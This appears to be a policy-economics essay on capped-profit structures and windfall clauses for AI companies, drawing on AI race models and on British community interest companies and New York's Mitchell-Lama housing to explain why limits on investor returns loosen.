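The 38% figure compares a firm that scored 0 with one that scored 1, but no firm scored above 0.88. A score of 0 also means only that nobody ticked the box, and every firm in the sample was popular enough for several people to choose it. (Because the calculation uses logarithms of wages, the gap is strictly about 32%.)

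The comparison also ignores industry. Oil companies, for example, may pay more than health care providers and have a worse reputation. After Nyborg and Zhang allowed for industry and other aspects of a firm's reputation, the gap fell to about 18% for men and 6% for women. A score one standard deviation (about 0.18) higher was associated with wages about 3% lower for men and 1% lower for women. They found no clear relationship when they used the hourly wages that young professionals had reported in the surveys.

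O'Keefe and colleagues also cite the economist Robert Frank, who compared the salaries of recent Cornell graduates. Other Cornell students rated employers and types of jobs for social responsibility. After allowing for sex, courses and grades, Frank found that jobs and firms with lower ratings paid substantially more. Like the Norwegian study, this shows only a correlation, and the responsible jobs may have been easier or more pleasant in other ways.

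Experiments are better evidence because researchers can vary what applicants know about an employer:

- Burbano, in *Can Companies Pay Less by Doing Good*, recruited workers on two online marketplaces, for a fictitious company on one and a real startup on the other. Prospective workers asked for less pay after learning about the employer's social responsibility.
- Hedblom, Hickman and List, in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up their own firm and hired real workers. Advertising the firm's social responsibility raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% increase in wages would have.
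- The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?* (2025) describes an experiment in Brazil in which job seekers rated invented job postings. They valued a sign of good environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices at about 10% of average wages. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, they had a reason to answer honestly, because a job site used their ratings to match them with real openings.
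- Dadon, Villeval and Zultan, in *Corporate social responsibility as a signal in the labor market* (2026), tested whether workers accept lower pay because they expect a responsible firm to treat them well in hard times. The overall results did not fully support this, although the effect appeared among men.

These studies make it likely that some workers will accept lower pay from a responsible employer, and the Brazilian figure of 10% is more credible than 38%. The effect may be larger for AI researchers than for most workers, since *ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity*, a follow-up to the Brazilian experiment, found the strongest preferences among highly educated, white and politically liberal people. But none of these experiments tested a promise as remote as a windfall clause, which might never cost the employer anything.

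Suppose an engineer earns $500,000 a year, holds $2 million of shares and values a windfall clause at 10% of salary. Over four years, the clause is worth $200,000 to the engineer. If it reduces the value of the shares by 5%, it costs the engineer $100,000, so the clause could help the company hire. The 10-fold cap in the earlier example costs $3.6 million on average, far more than $200,000 of goodwill would offset. OpenAI recruited leading researchers under its caps for six years, but it also offered high pay and a chance to work on some of the best-known AI systems.

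### Spending that costs investors nothing

Once investors have reached their caps, they have no financial reason to care about waste. Tern, the invented company from earlier, makes $50 million a year and has already paid its investors in full. If its managers spend an extra $10 million on their own pay and offices, the nonprofit receives $40 million instead of $50 million and the investors lose nothing. Before the investors reached their cap, they would have lost the $10 million themselves and probably objected.

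*The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* (Glaeser 2002) explains why a nonprofit may not object either. Its managers answer only to a board, which rarely answers to anyone outside, and they don't face the large shareholders and takeovers that managers of ordinary companies have to worry about. Glaeser argues that nonprofits often come to resemble workers' cooperatives, run largely for the benefit of their staff, and that the main restraint is competition with other organizations.

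Managers might also reinvest all the profits. OpenAI's caps limited only payouts, so a company with similar terms could keep building larger data centers for decades without paying its nonprofit anything. Reinvestment can benefit the nonprofit if it leads to larger payments later. But managers often enjoy running a bigger company for its own sake, and a nonprofit without its own experts would struggle to tell which investments were likely to increase its payments.

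A windfall clause causes a milder version of this problem. Before tax, $100 of wasteful spending costs shareholders $99 in the 1% bracket, $80 in the 20% bracket and $50 in the top bracket. Shareholders therefore always have some reason to object to waste, but O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a badly designed clause could lead firms to reduce their profits through unnecessary capital spending.

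### Lessons from regulated utilities

The best-known analysis of this kind of spending concerns utilities such as electricity companies. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, studied firms whose regulator limits their profits to a percentage of their capital. If R is revenue, W is labor costs, K is capital and s is the permitted rate of return, the rule is

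(R − W) / K ≤ s.

Regulators usually set the allowed rate of return, s, somewhat above r, the rate the firm pays for its capital. A firm at the limit with capital K therefore keeps (s − r) × K after paying for that capital, and can keep more by using more capital.

Suppose a utility has $1 billion of capital, which costs 8% a year to finance, and regulators let it earn 10%. It can then keep $20 million a year after financing costs. If it buys another $500 million of equipment, it spends $40 million a year on financing and saves only $30 million in wages. The purchase wastes $10 million a year but raises the permitted profit by the same amount. If the utility has enough market power, its customers pay for both the waste and the extra profit through higher prices.

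*The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a university lecture note, explains that a regulator makes this problem worse by lowering the allowed rate of return, s, until it almost equals the cost of capital, r. When the two rates are equal, the firm earns the same profit whatever it spends, so it has no reason to control costs. Investors who have reached a profit cap are in a similar position.

According to the lecture note, evidence from real utilities broadly suggests that they spend too much on capital, but differences between plants make comparisons difficult. Regulators can limit the problem by auditing investments or taking longer to approve price increases. While a utility waits for a higher price, it keeps any savings it makes.

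A company like OpenAI could not raise its investors' caps by buying a data center out of its profits, because the caps depended on how much money the investors had put in. The analogy with utilities therefore fails at the central step of the argument, which is that a utility can earn more by owning more equipment.

Investors could still raise their total limit by taking profits out and reinvesting them. Suppose a company has $10 billion in profits and wants to build a $10 billion data center. If it pays for the building directly, the caps stay the same. If it instead pays the $10 billion to its investors and they reinvest it under a new sixfold cap, they use up $10 billion of their old limit and gain $60 billion of new limit. The company gets the same data center, but up to $50 billion more could go to investors ahead of the nonprofit, so an alert nonprofit board would refuse the deal.

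A regulator limits a utility's profits by controlling the prices its customers pay, while a profit cap leaves prices alone and sends the excess to a nonprofit. A utility also often has no rivals, while an AI company that wastes money may lose customers to a cheaper competitor. Nobody has been able to observe these effects at OpenAI, because its investors never received their full capped returns.

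### Why customers may prefer weaker profit incentives

Weak profit incentives can also be useful. In *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) explain why even a completely selfish founder might start a nonprofit. Giving up the right to take the profits reassures customers, donors and employees that the founder will not cheat them later. This commitment works best when customers cannot easily check quality or write it into a contract.

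Suppose good care at a nursing home costs $1,000 a week per resident, and poor care costs $900. Families would pay $1,200 for good care but only $1,000 for poor care, and they cannot tell which they are getting until it is too late. The founder dislikes giving poor care as much as losing $70.

If the founder owns the home, cutting quality saves $100 but bothers the founder as much as losing $70 would, so the founder cuts it. Families expect this and pay only $1,000. The founder makes $100 but, after the discomfort of cutting quality, feels only $30 better off.

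If the home is a nonprofit, the founder can enjoy its surplus only through perks such as a nicer office or shorter hours. Suppose each dollar of perks is worth 50 cents to the founder. Cutting quality is worth only $50 to the founder, less than the $70 of discomfort it causes, so the founder keeps quality high. Families can predict this too and pay $1,200. The $200 surplus is worth $100 to the founder, more than the $30 the founder would get from owning the home.

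The perks that look like waste in Glaeser's account of nonprofits make the founder's promise believable here. According to SIOE, a society for institutional and organizational economics, nonprofits make sense when the benefit of cutting quality less outweighs the harm from weaker cost control. An AI company's customers also have trouble checking some kinds of quality, such as how carefully the company tested a model or what it does with their data.

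A profit cap gives customers no reassurance about corner-cutting until investors are close to the limit. Investors below a 100-fold cap gain as much from each dollar saved by cutting corners as they would in an ordinary company. A windfall clause has even less effect at first, since a signatory keeps more than 99% of its profits until they reach windfall size. While OpenAI's investors were far from their cap, any reassurance for customers had to come mainly from the nonprofit's control of the company.

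## Would sharing the winnings make AI companies race less?

A company that expects to share its winnings has less reason to cut corners to win. If this effect is large enough, a windfall clause could make AI development safer as well as spread the money. Formal models support the idea, but the benefit is small unless companies pledge much more than the 2020 report's illustrative rates would require. The effect could also reverse if the winner's managers control the donations. Nobody has tested this on real companies, because none is known to have signed a windfall clause.

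### A race between two firms

The most detailed analysis is *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack. It adds a windfall clause to Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's 2016 model of an AI race.

Each firm in the model has a capability, which measures how fast it could develop transformative AI if it took no precautions. Capabilities are random and lie between 0 and some maximum. Each firm then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the firm with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster.

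Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a firm, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad the firm considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. If e is 0.5, the firm considers losing half as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that e is 0.5, the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can win only with a safety level below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of less than 0.2. Losing gives it 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it lets the leader win. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.3. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.3, more than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

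The leader therefore stops at 0.4. In general, its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader takes large risks when its rival is close behind or badly wants to avoid losing.

For two firms with a maximum capability of 2, averaging over all possible leads gives a disaster risk of

e/2 − e²/12.

At e = 0.5, the risk is 22.9%. Each firm wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.771 × (1 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.578.

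### What a pledge changes

Now suppose that every firm promises to donate a share τ of the prize if it wins. Firms may not value the donation as much as money they keep. The model measures this with donation enmity, written d below, which is how bad a firm considers the donation on the same scale where disaster is 1. If no disaster happens, the payoffs are:

- **Winner:** (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d)
- **Loser:** (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)

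If τ is 0.5 and d is 0.2, winning is worth 0.9 instead of 1 and losing is worth 0.65 instead of 0.5, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. A follower then has less to gain by choosing a lower safety level than the leader, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.72.

The pledge has the same effect on safety as multiplying e by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). In this example, that reduces e from 0.5 to 0.278, and the formula then gives a disaster risk of 13.2%. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.578 to 0.672 because the firm gains more from the lower chance of disaster than it loses by giving up part of the prize.

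The table shows the results for other pledges, still with a donation enmity of 0.2.

| Share of the prize pledged | Disaster risk | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.9% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 21.2% | 0.59 |
| 34% | 16.7% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 13.2% | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

The 10% and 34% rows are roughly the shares of profit that firms earning 2% and 20% of gross world product would give up under the 2020 report's illustrative rates. A 10% pledge lowers the disaster risk by less than two percentage points, so a clause meant to slow a race would need much higher rates.

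### Why firms might pledge everything

If every firm pledges the whole prize, nobody gains by winning, so the leader can be completely safe. Each firm's payoff is then 1 − d, win or lose, where d is its donation enmity, or how much it dislikes the donation. Firms prefer this to having no clause as long as 1 − d is at least 0.578, so d can be at most about 0.42. Above that, they refuse to pledge everything, even though doing so would eliminate the risk of disaster.

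Bova and colleagues find that this limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous. More competitors, for example, make it likelier that the two most capable firms are close together. These figures follow from their equations, with e at 0.5 and the maximum capability at 2:

| Number of firms | Disaster risk with no clause | Expected payoff with no clause | Highest donation enmity at which firms pledge everything |
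|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 32% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.19 | 0.81 |

With three or more firms, the limit is above 0.5. Firms would then pledge everything even if they disliked the donation slightly more than a rival's victory. The limit also rises when enmity is higher or when the maximum capability is lower, which brings firms closer together in capability. With two firms and a maximum capability of 1 instead of 2, the limit is 0.56.

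The worse a firm expects to do without a clause, the more it will give up to get one. This incentive works only if managers believe the race is dangerous, because a manager who thinks a disaster is practically impossible sees the donation as a plain loss, whatever the real danger. Bova and colleagues also warn policymakers against making a race more dangerous to get firms to sign, because the negotiations might fail.

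### Signing before or after a leader emerges

These results assume that firms sign before anyone knows who is ahead, but firms could also sign once they know each other's capabilities. They would then have to pledge at least (1 − s)/(1 − ds) of the prize to make the leader completely safe, where s is the leader's safety level without a clause and d is the donation enmity. For the leader that is 0.2 ahead, s is 0.4, so with a donation enmity of 0.2 the firms would have to pledge about 65% of the prize. This would raise the leader's payoff from 0.40 to 0.87 and the follower's from 0.20 to 0.70.

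When firms sign late, the highest acceptable donation enmity is 1/(1 + s), which is never below 0.5. In the two-firm example, its average over all possible leads is 0.59, compared with 0.42 for early signing. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms often have more reason to join late than early, and that firms that signed early would have no incentive to leave mid-race.

The second conclusion is too strong. A leader at least 0.5 ahead is already completely safe, so any pledge only costs it money. This happens in 56% of cases in the two-firm example. The average of 0.59 counts each of these cases as 0.5, although the leader would not agree to pledge anything. If the firms had signed the 50% pledge early, the leader would be better off canceling it whenever it was more than 0.45 ahead, which happens in 60% of cases, so only an enforceable contract would keep it in the pledge.

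Knowing who is ahead also affects how dangerous the race is. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing for a dangerous military technology. In the model, revealing capabilities makes the race safer if rivals learn that they are far apart, but more dangerous if they learn that they are close. Races in the model are also usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

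### What the model takes for granted

The case for signing rests on four assumptions.

- **Every rival signs.** In the model, the clause takes effect only once all competitors have joined.
- **Firms keep their promises.** A court might not be able to make a very powerful company pay.
- **A disaster harms every firm equally.** If a company expected to survive an accident that ruined its rivals, it would gain less from a safer race.
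- **Nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster.** A firm that could earn one safely would gain nothing from the pledge to offset its cost.

The first assumption matters less for safety than for firms' willingness to sign. If only one of the two firms makes the 50% pledge, with a donation enmity of 0.2, applying the same reasoning to each firm separately gives an average disaster risk of 18.5%, still below the original 22.9%. But the signatory's expected payoff falls from 0.578 to 0.574, while its rival's rises to 0.669 even though the rival pledged nothing.

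The rival would get 0.672 if it signed too, so it gains almost nothing by joining. Each firm would rather wait for the other to go first. A clause that starts only when everyone has signed solves this problem, but it lets any single company block the agreement. It would also fail if a developer nobody had counted entered the race later.

### If managers direct the donations

In 2023 Larks, the forum user who had questioned the clause's effect on taxes, argued in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the clause could make companies race harder. Larks expected that managers would in practice decide where the donations went. They could not spend the money on personal luxuries, but many technology executives care about political causes and disagree with one another about them, so a huge charitable fund could be almost as good to them as personal wealth.

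A commenter summarized the argument with an example, which Larks endorsed, in which a founder owns 10% of a company and the clause takes half its profits. Without the clause, the founder gets $10 of every $100 in profit. With it, the founder gets $5 and controls another $50 in donations. The clause therefore makes winning more attractive if the founder values controlling a dollar of donations at more than 10 cents of personal money. For a hired chief executive with a 1% stake, the threshold is one cent.

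Losing would also become worse. Executives at losing companies might watch the winner spend trillions of dollars on causes they oppose. They probably also own some of the winner's shares through investment funds, and the clause would reduce what those shares pay. Larks considers this last effect less important.

In the model, Larks's objection amounts to high donation enmity among the losers. Bova and colleagues give winners and losers the same donation enmity. Under that assumption, high enmity can stop firms from signing, but it can never make the race more dangerous than it would be with no clause. Larks's objection requires winners and losers to have different levels of enmity, because only the winner chooses the causes.

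If both firms have pledged half the prize, and donation enmity is 0.1 for the winner and 0.8 for the loser, winning is worth 0.95 and losing is worth 0.35. The pledges widen the gap between them from 0.5 to 0.6 and raise the disaster risk from 22.9% to 28.3%. If the winner's donation enmity stays at 0.1, the clause makes the race more dangerous whenever the loser's is above 0.55.

Each firm's expected payoff also falls, from 0.58 to 0.47, so firms that foresaw this would not sign. The danger is greater if they sign expecting an independent charity and the winner's managers later gain control of it.

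### Independent trusts and beneficiaries named in advance

One reply is that every design sketched in the 2020 report gives the money to a body outside the company. Larks answered that no company had yet set up such a body, and that managers would probably have a large say in its design. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the public could elect some of the people who distribute the money, but they also report that American courts have let managers direct corporate gifts to their "pet charities".

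Larks's worry is more credible because the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit overlap. An independent trust would address this worry only if its founding documents barred the company's managers from choosing the trustees.

Another commenter suggested having the company's board supervise the donations. Larks expected a board to block flagrant abuse but leave managers free to choose among ordinary causes. Many technology founders hold shares with extra votes or have filled their boards with friends.

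Shareholders could instead direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. The founder with 10% would then control only $5 of the $50, and winning would be no more attractive than without the clause, unless the founder valued donations more than personal money. Larks agreed that this would improve managers' incentives. But shareholders who already give to charity could cut their other donations by the same amount, so the clause might change little.

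Larks's solution is for every company to name the same beneficiaries in advance, so that the money would go to the same place whoever won. In the model, winners and losers would again have the same donation enmity, so the clause could not make the race worse. Companies would still refuse to sign if they disliked the beneficiaries too much.

Larks considers several candidates, none of them ideal:

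| Beneficiary | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world, in equal cash payments | Does not favor any group | Hard to carry out |
| The United Nations | Represents most people, at least in theory | Wasteful |
| The US government | Relatively benevolent by historical standards | Wasteful, and excludes most of the world |
| A world stock fund that never sells | Subsidizes global growth | Transfers wealth to investors |
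| Investors in all companies developing advanced AI | Could reduce the incentive to race | Probably breaks antitrust law |

A Chinese company would be unlikely to agree to pay the US government, so giving cash to everyone looks like the best option in an international race. The Windfall Trust's planned basic income would also leave managers little choice about who benefits. Larks insists on cash because a promise to spend money on people's behalf would give someone the power to decide how to spend it. Cash payments seem to be the best answer to the objection, but they give up the flexibility to fund whatever does the most good.

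### Paying rivals instead of charities

The investors in Larks's table would include the losing companies' investors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows why paying the loser could be especially effective. In Tan's model, two countries decide when to deploy AGI. A disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so fear of a disaster gives neither country a reason to let the other go first.

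Suppose deploying AGI costs $1 trillion and has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each of two countries $10 trillion. Deployment is worthwhile for the two countries together only if AGI is worth at least $6.25 trillion. But if the winner takes everything, each country would rather go first when AGI is worth more than $1.25 trillion. Between those two values, competition leads countries to deploy AGI even though it is bad for the two of them together.

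If the winner had to give its rival 40% of the value, neither country would rush until AGI was worth $6.25 trillion. The required share rises toward half as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan presents a windfall clause as a way to share the value with the rival, but the clause proposed in 2020 would give the money to charity. In Tan's equations, a 40% donation to charity would raise the threshold only from $1.25 trillion to about $2.1 trillion, and reaching $6.25 trillion would take an 80% donation.

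Each dollar the winner pays the rival narrows the gap between winning and losing by two dollars, because the winner has a dollar less and the loser a dollar more. A dollar donated to charity narrows the gap by only one dollar, because it only makes winning less profitable. This is true even if both countries value the charity equally, since each gets the same benefit from the donation whoever wins.

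*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. When the prize is half of the industry's final value, the labs use 50% of their computing power for this research, and their race carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Halving the prize to a quarter of the final value lowers that share to about 8% and the risk to 49%.

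Halving the prize's share this way means shrinking the prize by two-thirds, because the rest of the industry's value stays the same. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests that a clause that took 10% of the prize would lower the risk only to about 72%. Gan does not model a windfall clause or the benefits of donations, and the starting risk is an illustrative assumption. Even so, both this model and the one by Bova and colleagues suggest that modest donations would barely slow a race.

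Gan also estimates that the risk would fall to 12% if the prize no longer depended on speed at all, and to 6% if a rule directly limited every lab to the research level best for the industry as a whole. In the model, the safety audits that six AI and chip companies accepted in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up.

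Other recent work considers sharing the technology as well as the profits. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, write that sharing AI's benefits could make a race less intense by making it less harmful to lose. But they warn that sharing advanced systems, or the resources to build them, could also intensify competition. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests sharing AI technology to attract countries behind the frontier to a safety treaty. This could bring more countries into the treaty, but they would not be the ones leading the race.

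*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a broker that would help labs share computing power and data. Since cooperation would speed up progress, the broker would charge a fee large enough to cover the added risk of catastrophe. Labs that tried to bypass the broker would risk losing access to later deals, which would give all labs a continuing reason to cooperate.

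Any promise to share profits after a victory is weak because the winner may no longer need anyone's cooperation. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the leader stops sharing, the other country can start racing again, so the pact can work even when nobody would believe a promise of money. But when the rewards for winning are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small.

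## Why do limits on returns tend to loosen, and what makes them last?

OpenAI's profit cap, a private agreement, lasted less than seven years. Some of the limits that governments have set on investors' returns by law have loosened too. There are four plausible explanations, each with its own prediction about when a limit will loosen and who will gain.

- **The stakes grow.** A limit costs investors nothing until the business could pay them more than it allows. Pressure to loosen it should be strongest when and where it holds back the most money.
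- **The company needs new capital.** New investors can refuse to pay in until they get better terms. Limits should then loosen around the time of fundraising, and mainly for new money, because the company already has the old investors' money.
- **The beneficiaries are scattered.** Investors are few and know what they stand to gain, while the public has nobody to bargain for it. Limits should last longer where the beneficiaries are organized or have a vote.
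- **The guardian gains from growth too.** Whoever has the power to refuse a change may also want the business to expand. The guardian should then propose or approve the loosening itself.

Two older cases help to test these predictions: a type of British company and a New York housing program.

### British community interest companies

A community interest company (CIC) is a British company that must use its assets and most of its profits to benefit a community. Many run cafés, community centers or health services. Some have private shareholders, and the 2005 rules limited their dividends in two ways. A per-share cap limited the yearly dividend on each share to a percentage of what the CIC was originally paid for it. An aggregate cap limited total dividends to 35% of profits. A third cap limited the interest on loans whose interest depended on the company's performance, since investors could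 otherwise have used these loans to get around the dividend caps.

The Regulator of Community Interest Companies' *Changes to the Dividend and Interest Caps for Community Interest Companies* (2013) describes how and why these limits changed. "Base rate" in the table is the Bank of England's interest rate.

| Period | Yearly dividend per share | All dividends together | Performance-related interest |
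|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2010 | Base rate + 5 points | 35% of profits | Base rate + 4 points |
| 2010 to 2014 | 20% | 35% of profits | 10% |
| Since October 2014 | No cap | 35% of profits | 20% |

High stakes do not explain these changes. In late 2013 the per-share cap applied to only 1,107 of the 8,666 CICs. Very few CICs had ever declared a dividend by then, and almost all of those that did had miscalculated it.

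The need for capital explains much more of the loosening. Sara Burgess, then the regulator of community interest companies (CICs), wrote that social entrepreneurs looking for money avoided CICs and that major investors had told her the same. Fewer than a quarter of CICs had shares, compared with over 95% of ordinary companies. The government was also planning a tax relief for investment in social enterprises, which would help little if investors still disliked the shares.

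The 2014 change also applied to dividends on existing shares, including those of founders who had put in almost no money. In one of Burgess's examples, four founders hold a single £1 share each, and their CIC makes £2,858. The aggregate cap allows £1,000 of that to be paid as dividends. Under the 20% cap each founder could have received 20 pence, and without it each receives £250. Burgess defended this as a reward for "sweat equity", the work that founders put in during the early years. The higher interest cap, by contrast, applied only to new loans, because the rate for each loan is fixed for its lifetime. That is closer to what we would expect if limits were loosened simply because companies needed capital.

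The communities that CICs serve had little part in the decision. The 38 respondents to Burgess's questions were 12 professional bodies, nine representative bodies, seven funders, six CICs, two public authorities and two individuals. Twenty-two respondents, many of them funders and investment bodies, thought the double cap too cumbersome. Nine disagreed, including many organizations close to the cooperative movement. Some of the representative bodies may have had the communities' interests in mind, but no respondent was there specifically to represent them.

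Burgess could raise or lower the per-share cap with a minister's approval, but only new legislation could abolish it. In July 2014 a House of Lords committee debated abolishing the cap. According to Hansard (2014), the official record of Parliament, Lord Hodgson, who had reviewed charity law for the government, did not oppose this but called it "one small whittling away" of the differences between types of organization. He said that a change to the "asset lock", the rule that keeps a CIC's assets for its community, would be a red signal instead of a yellow one. The committee agreed to abolish the cap that afternoon.

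The guardian's interest in growth made it receptive to investors' complaints, but it did not give way on everything. Burgess wanted CICs to become "the model of choice", and the Regulator of Community Interest Companies' *Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025) still lists supporting their growth as part of the office's mission. She nevertheless turned down requests to raise the aggregate cap to 49% and to abolish the interest cap.

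### New York's Mitchell-Lama housing

New York State created the Mitchell-Lama program in 1955 to get housing built for people on moderate incomes. The state or a city lent a developer 90–95% of the cost at low interest and cut the property taxes. In return, the owner accepted controlled rents and a dividend of at most 6% a year on the money invested. Some buildings were rentals, and others were cooperatives owned by their residents.

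The limit on dividends changed little. It rose to 7.5% in 1969, according to a tenant coalition's *Legislative History of the Mitchell-Lama Buy-Out Provision*. The change to owners' right to leave the program mattered more, because the limit no longer applied once they left.

| Law of | Earliest exit | What the owner had to give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Never | Not applicable |
| 1957 | After 35 years | The rest of the mortgage, all the property taxes saved, and any surplus from selling the building |
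| 1959 | After 15 years | The rest of the mortgage |
| 1960 | After 20 years | The rest of the mortgage |

Suppose a developer puts $1 million into a building that costs $20 million and borrows the rest. The 6% limit allows a dividend of $60,000 a year. Twenty years later the developer still owes $15 million, but the building would be worth $30 million at market rents. Leaving the program is then worth $15 million, equal to 250 years of dividends. Under the 1957 law the developer would have had to hand over that surplus, and so would have had little reason to leave.

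The state loosened the exit rule to attract capital. Nelson Rockefeller became governor in 1959 after promising more housing, and officials worried that building was slow and that nearly all of it was cooperatives. They hoped an early exit would bring in developers of rental housing. The new terms applied only to new investment, as the capital explanation predicts. Under the current law (New York State Senate, *Voluntary dissolution*), owners with loans from before May 1959 still have to wait 35 years, get an agency's consent and repay the taxes they saved.

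Cities supervised many of the buildings, and officials expected them to gain from early exits too, because owners would repay their mortgages and start paying full taxes. The people with the most to lose were future tenants of buildings that did not exist yet, so they had no way to object. Officials also believed the housing shortage was temporary.

The first owner left in 1984, at a 240-unit development in Rochester, and rents there immediately rose by an average of 40%. In New York City, more than 24,000 of about 149,000 homes had left by February 2004, according to the New York City Comptroller (2004), the city's chief financial officer. (These figures include an older, much smaller program called Limited Dividend housing.)

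The timing and location of the exits fit the idea that limits loosen when the stakes are high. By 2004 every city-supervised Mitchell-Lama development already had the right to leave, but most had stayed. The Comptroller's office linked the faster pace of exits to rising property prices, low interest rates and mortgages nearly paid off. Eleven more developments had given notice, nine of them in Manhattan, where market rents were highest. The office later counted another 12,603 homes that had left since 2004, 62% of them in Manhattan, according to CityRealty.

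But high stakes do not explain why landlords left so much more often than cooperatives. Mironova, Thompson and Stein told the state legislature in *Testimony* that the city's rentals fell from about 67,000 to 31,000 by 2018, a loss of 54%. The cooperatives lost about 5,000 of their 69,000 apartments, or 7%, even though they had a similar right to leave and their residents could gain a great deal by doing so. At Southbridge Towers in Lower Manhattan, residents who sold after their cooperative left made hundreds of thousands of dollars each, according to Scofield, Combs and Barr (2022).

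The main difference is who decides. A landlord can decide alone and collects the whole gain, while the tenants bear the cost. A cooperative needs the votes of a large majority of its residents, who would have to pay full property taxes if they stayed. Location explains part of the gap, because cooperatives made up most of the program's homes in Queens and the Bronx, where prices were lower, but the gap is so large that location probably doesn't explain most of it.

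Tenants also became harder to ignore once they had moved in and organized. In 1984 the state senate passed a bill to shorten the wait to 15 years. After vocal opposition, the governor appeared to back away from it, and the other chamber voted to lengthen the wait to 25 years. The wait is still 20 years. In the 2000s tenants campaigned against investors who were buying up subsidized buildings, and Mironova and colleagues credit the tenants with helping to slow the losses. But the city paid landlords billions of dollars to keep many of the buildings affordable.

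### How the explanations fit OpenAI

All four explanations fit OpenAI, so its case alone cannot show which matters most. But the 2023 increase came with new money from Microsoft, long before any investor's returns neared a cap, so it looks like a concession made to raise capital. The 2025 change also freed earlier investors from their caps. A need for capital does not explain that, so weak representation of the beneficiaries and the board's divided interests probably mattered too.

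### Were the limits badly set to begin with?

A more charitable reading is that the limits were mistakes, which loosening corrected. This reading is strongest for the CICs' original per-share cap, which moved with the Bank of England's base rate. When the rules took effect in 2005, the base rate was 4.75%, so a share could pay nearly 10% a year. By 2009 the Bank had cut the rate to 0.5% in response to the financial crisis, which lowered the cap to 5.5% even though nobody had decided that CIC investors should earn less. Civil Society's *Regulator raises CIC dividend cap to 20 per cent* reports that the lower cap had made CICs uncompetitive.

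The 20% cap that replaced it had a different flaw, because it was based on a share's original price. If a CIC grew and its £1 shares came to be worth £100 each, a buyer at that price could still receive only 20 pence a year per share, a return of 0.2%. Early investors therefore had trouble selling. The cap could also add little for the community, since the aggregate cap already ensured that 65% of profits stayed in the company or went to the community.

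Even so, there was little evidence that abolishing the cap would help. Raising it in 2010 had not led more CICs to issue shares. Burgess concluded that the cap should be abolished, but it could equally mean that the cap was never the main obstacle. She also called the cap a contributory factor in the high failure rate of CICs, although about seven-eighths of them were not subject to it. She expected close to 1,000 CICs, about 11% of the register, to dissolve in 2013. In 2024–25, a decade after the cap was abolished, 3,832 dissolved, or about 10%.

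The CIC Association, which represents community interest companies, had proposed a narrower change that would link the per-share cap to profits instead of the original share price. When a member of the Lords asked how this compared with the government's plan, the minister could not answer and promised to look into it.

A charitable reading of Mitchell-Lama is that a permanent limit would have produced much less rental housing. Rental construction did overtake cooperatives after 1959, and the homes that later left the program had been affordable for at least 20 years by then. But Rockefeller's government also halved the share of the cost that developers had to pay themselves, to 5%, and set up a new agency to lend to them, so it is hard to tell how much the exit right added. In the earlier example, a developer who foresaw the $15 million gain and discounted future money at 10% a year would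 have valued it at about $2.2 million at the start, more than four times the value of 20 years of dividends. A developer who expected no rise in prices would have valued the exit right at far less.

The two readings are compatible, because investors have the strongest reason to point out a limit's flaws. A useful test is whether a change fixes the flaw without changing the beneficiaries' share. Dropping the link to the base rate passes fairly well. The 1959 law fails because, besides shortening the wait, it let owners keep the surplus and the tax savings.

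### How far do these cases generalize?

Two government programs and one company are a small sample, and probably a biased one. Limits that change produce consultations, debates and lawsuits, so they are better documented than limits that hold and more likely to be chosen as cases. These cases show that limits can loosen even when they are written into law, but not how often this happens. To measure that, researchers would have to list many limits when they are adopted and follow all of them.

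Some changes made it harder to leave New York's Mitchell-Lama housing program. The state lengthened the wait from 15 years to 20 in 1960. According to Habitat Magazine's *New Meeting Requirements for Mitchell-Lama Shareholders*, a 2021 law raised the vote a cooperative needs to leave from 67% to 80% and imposed a five-year pause after a failed vote.

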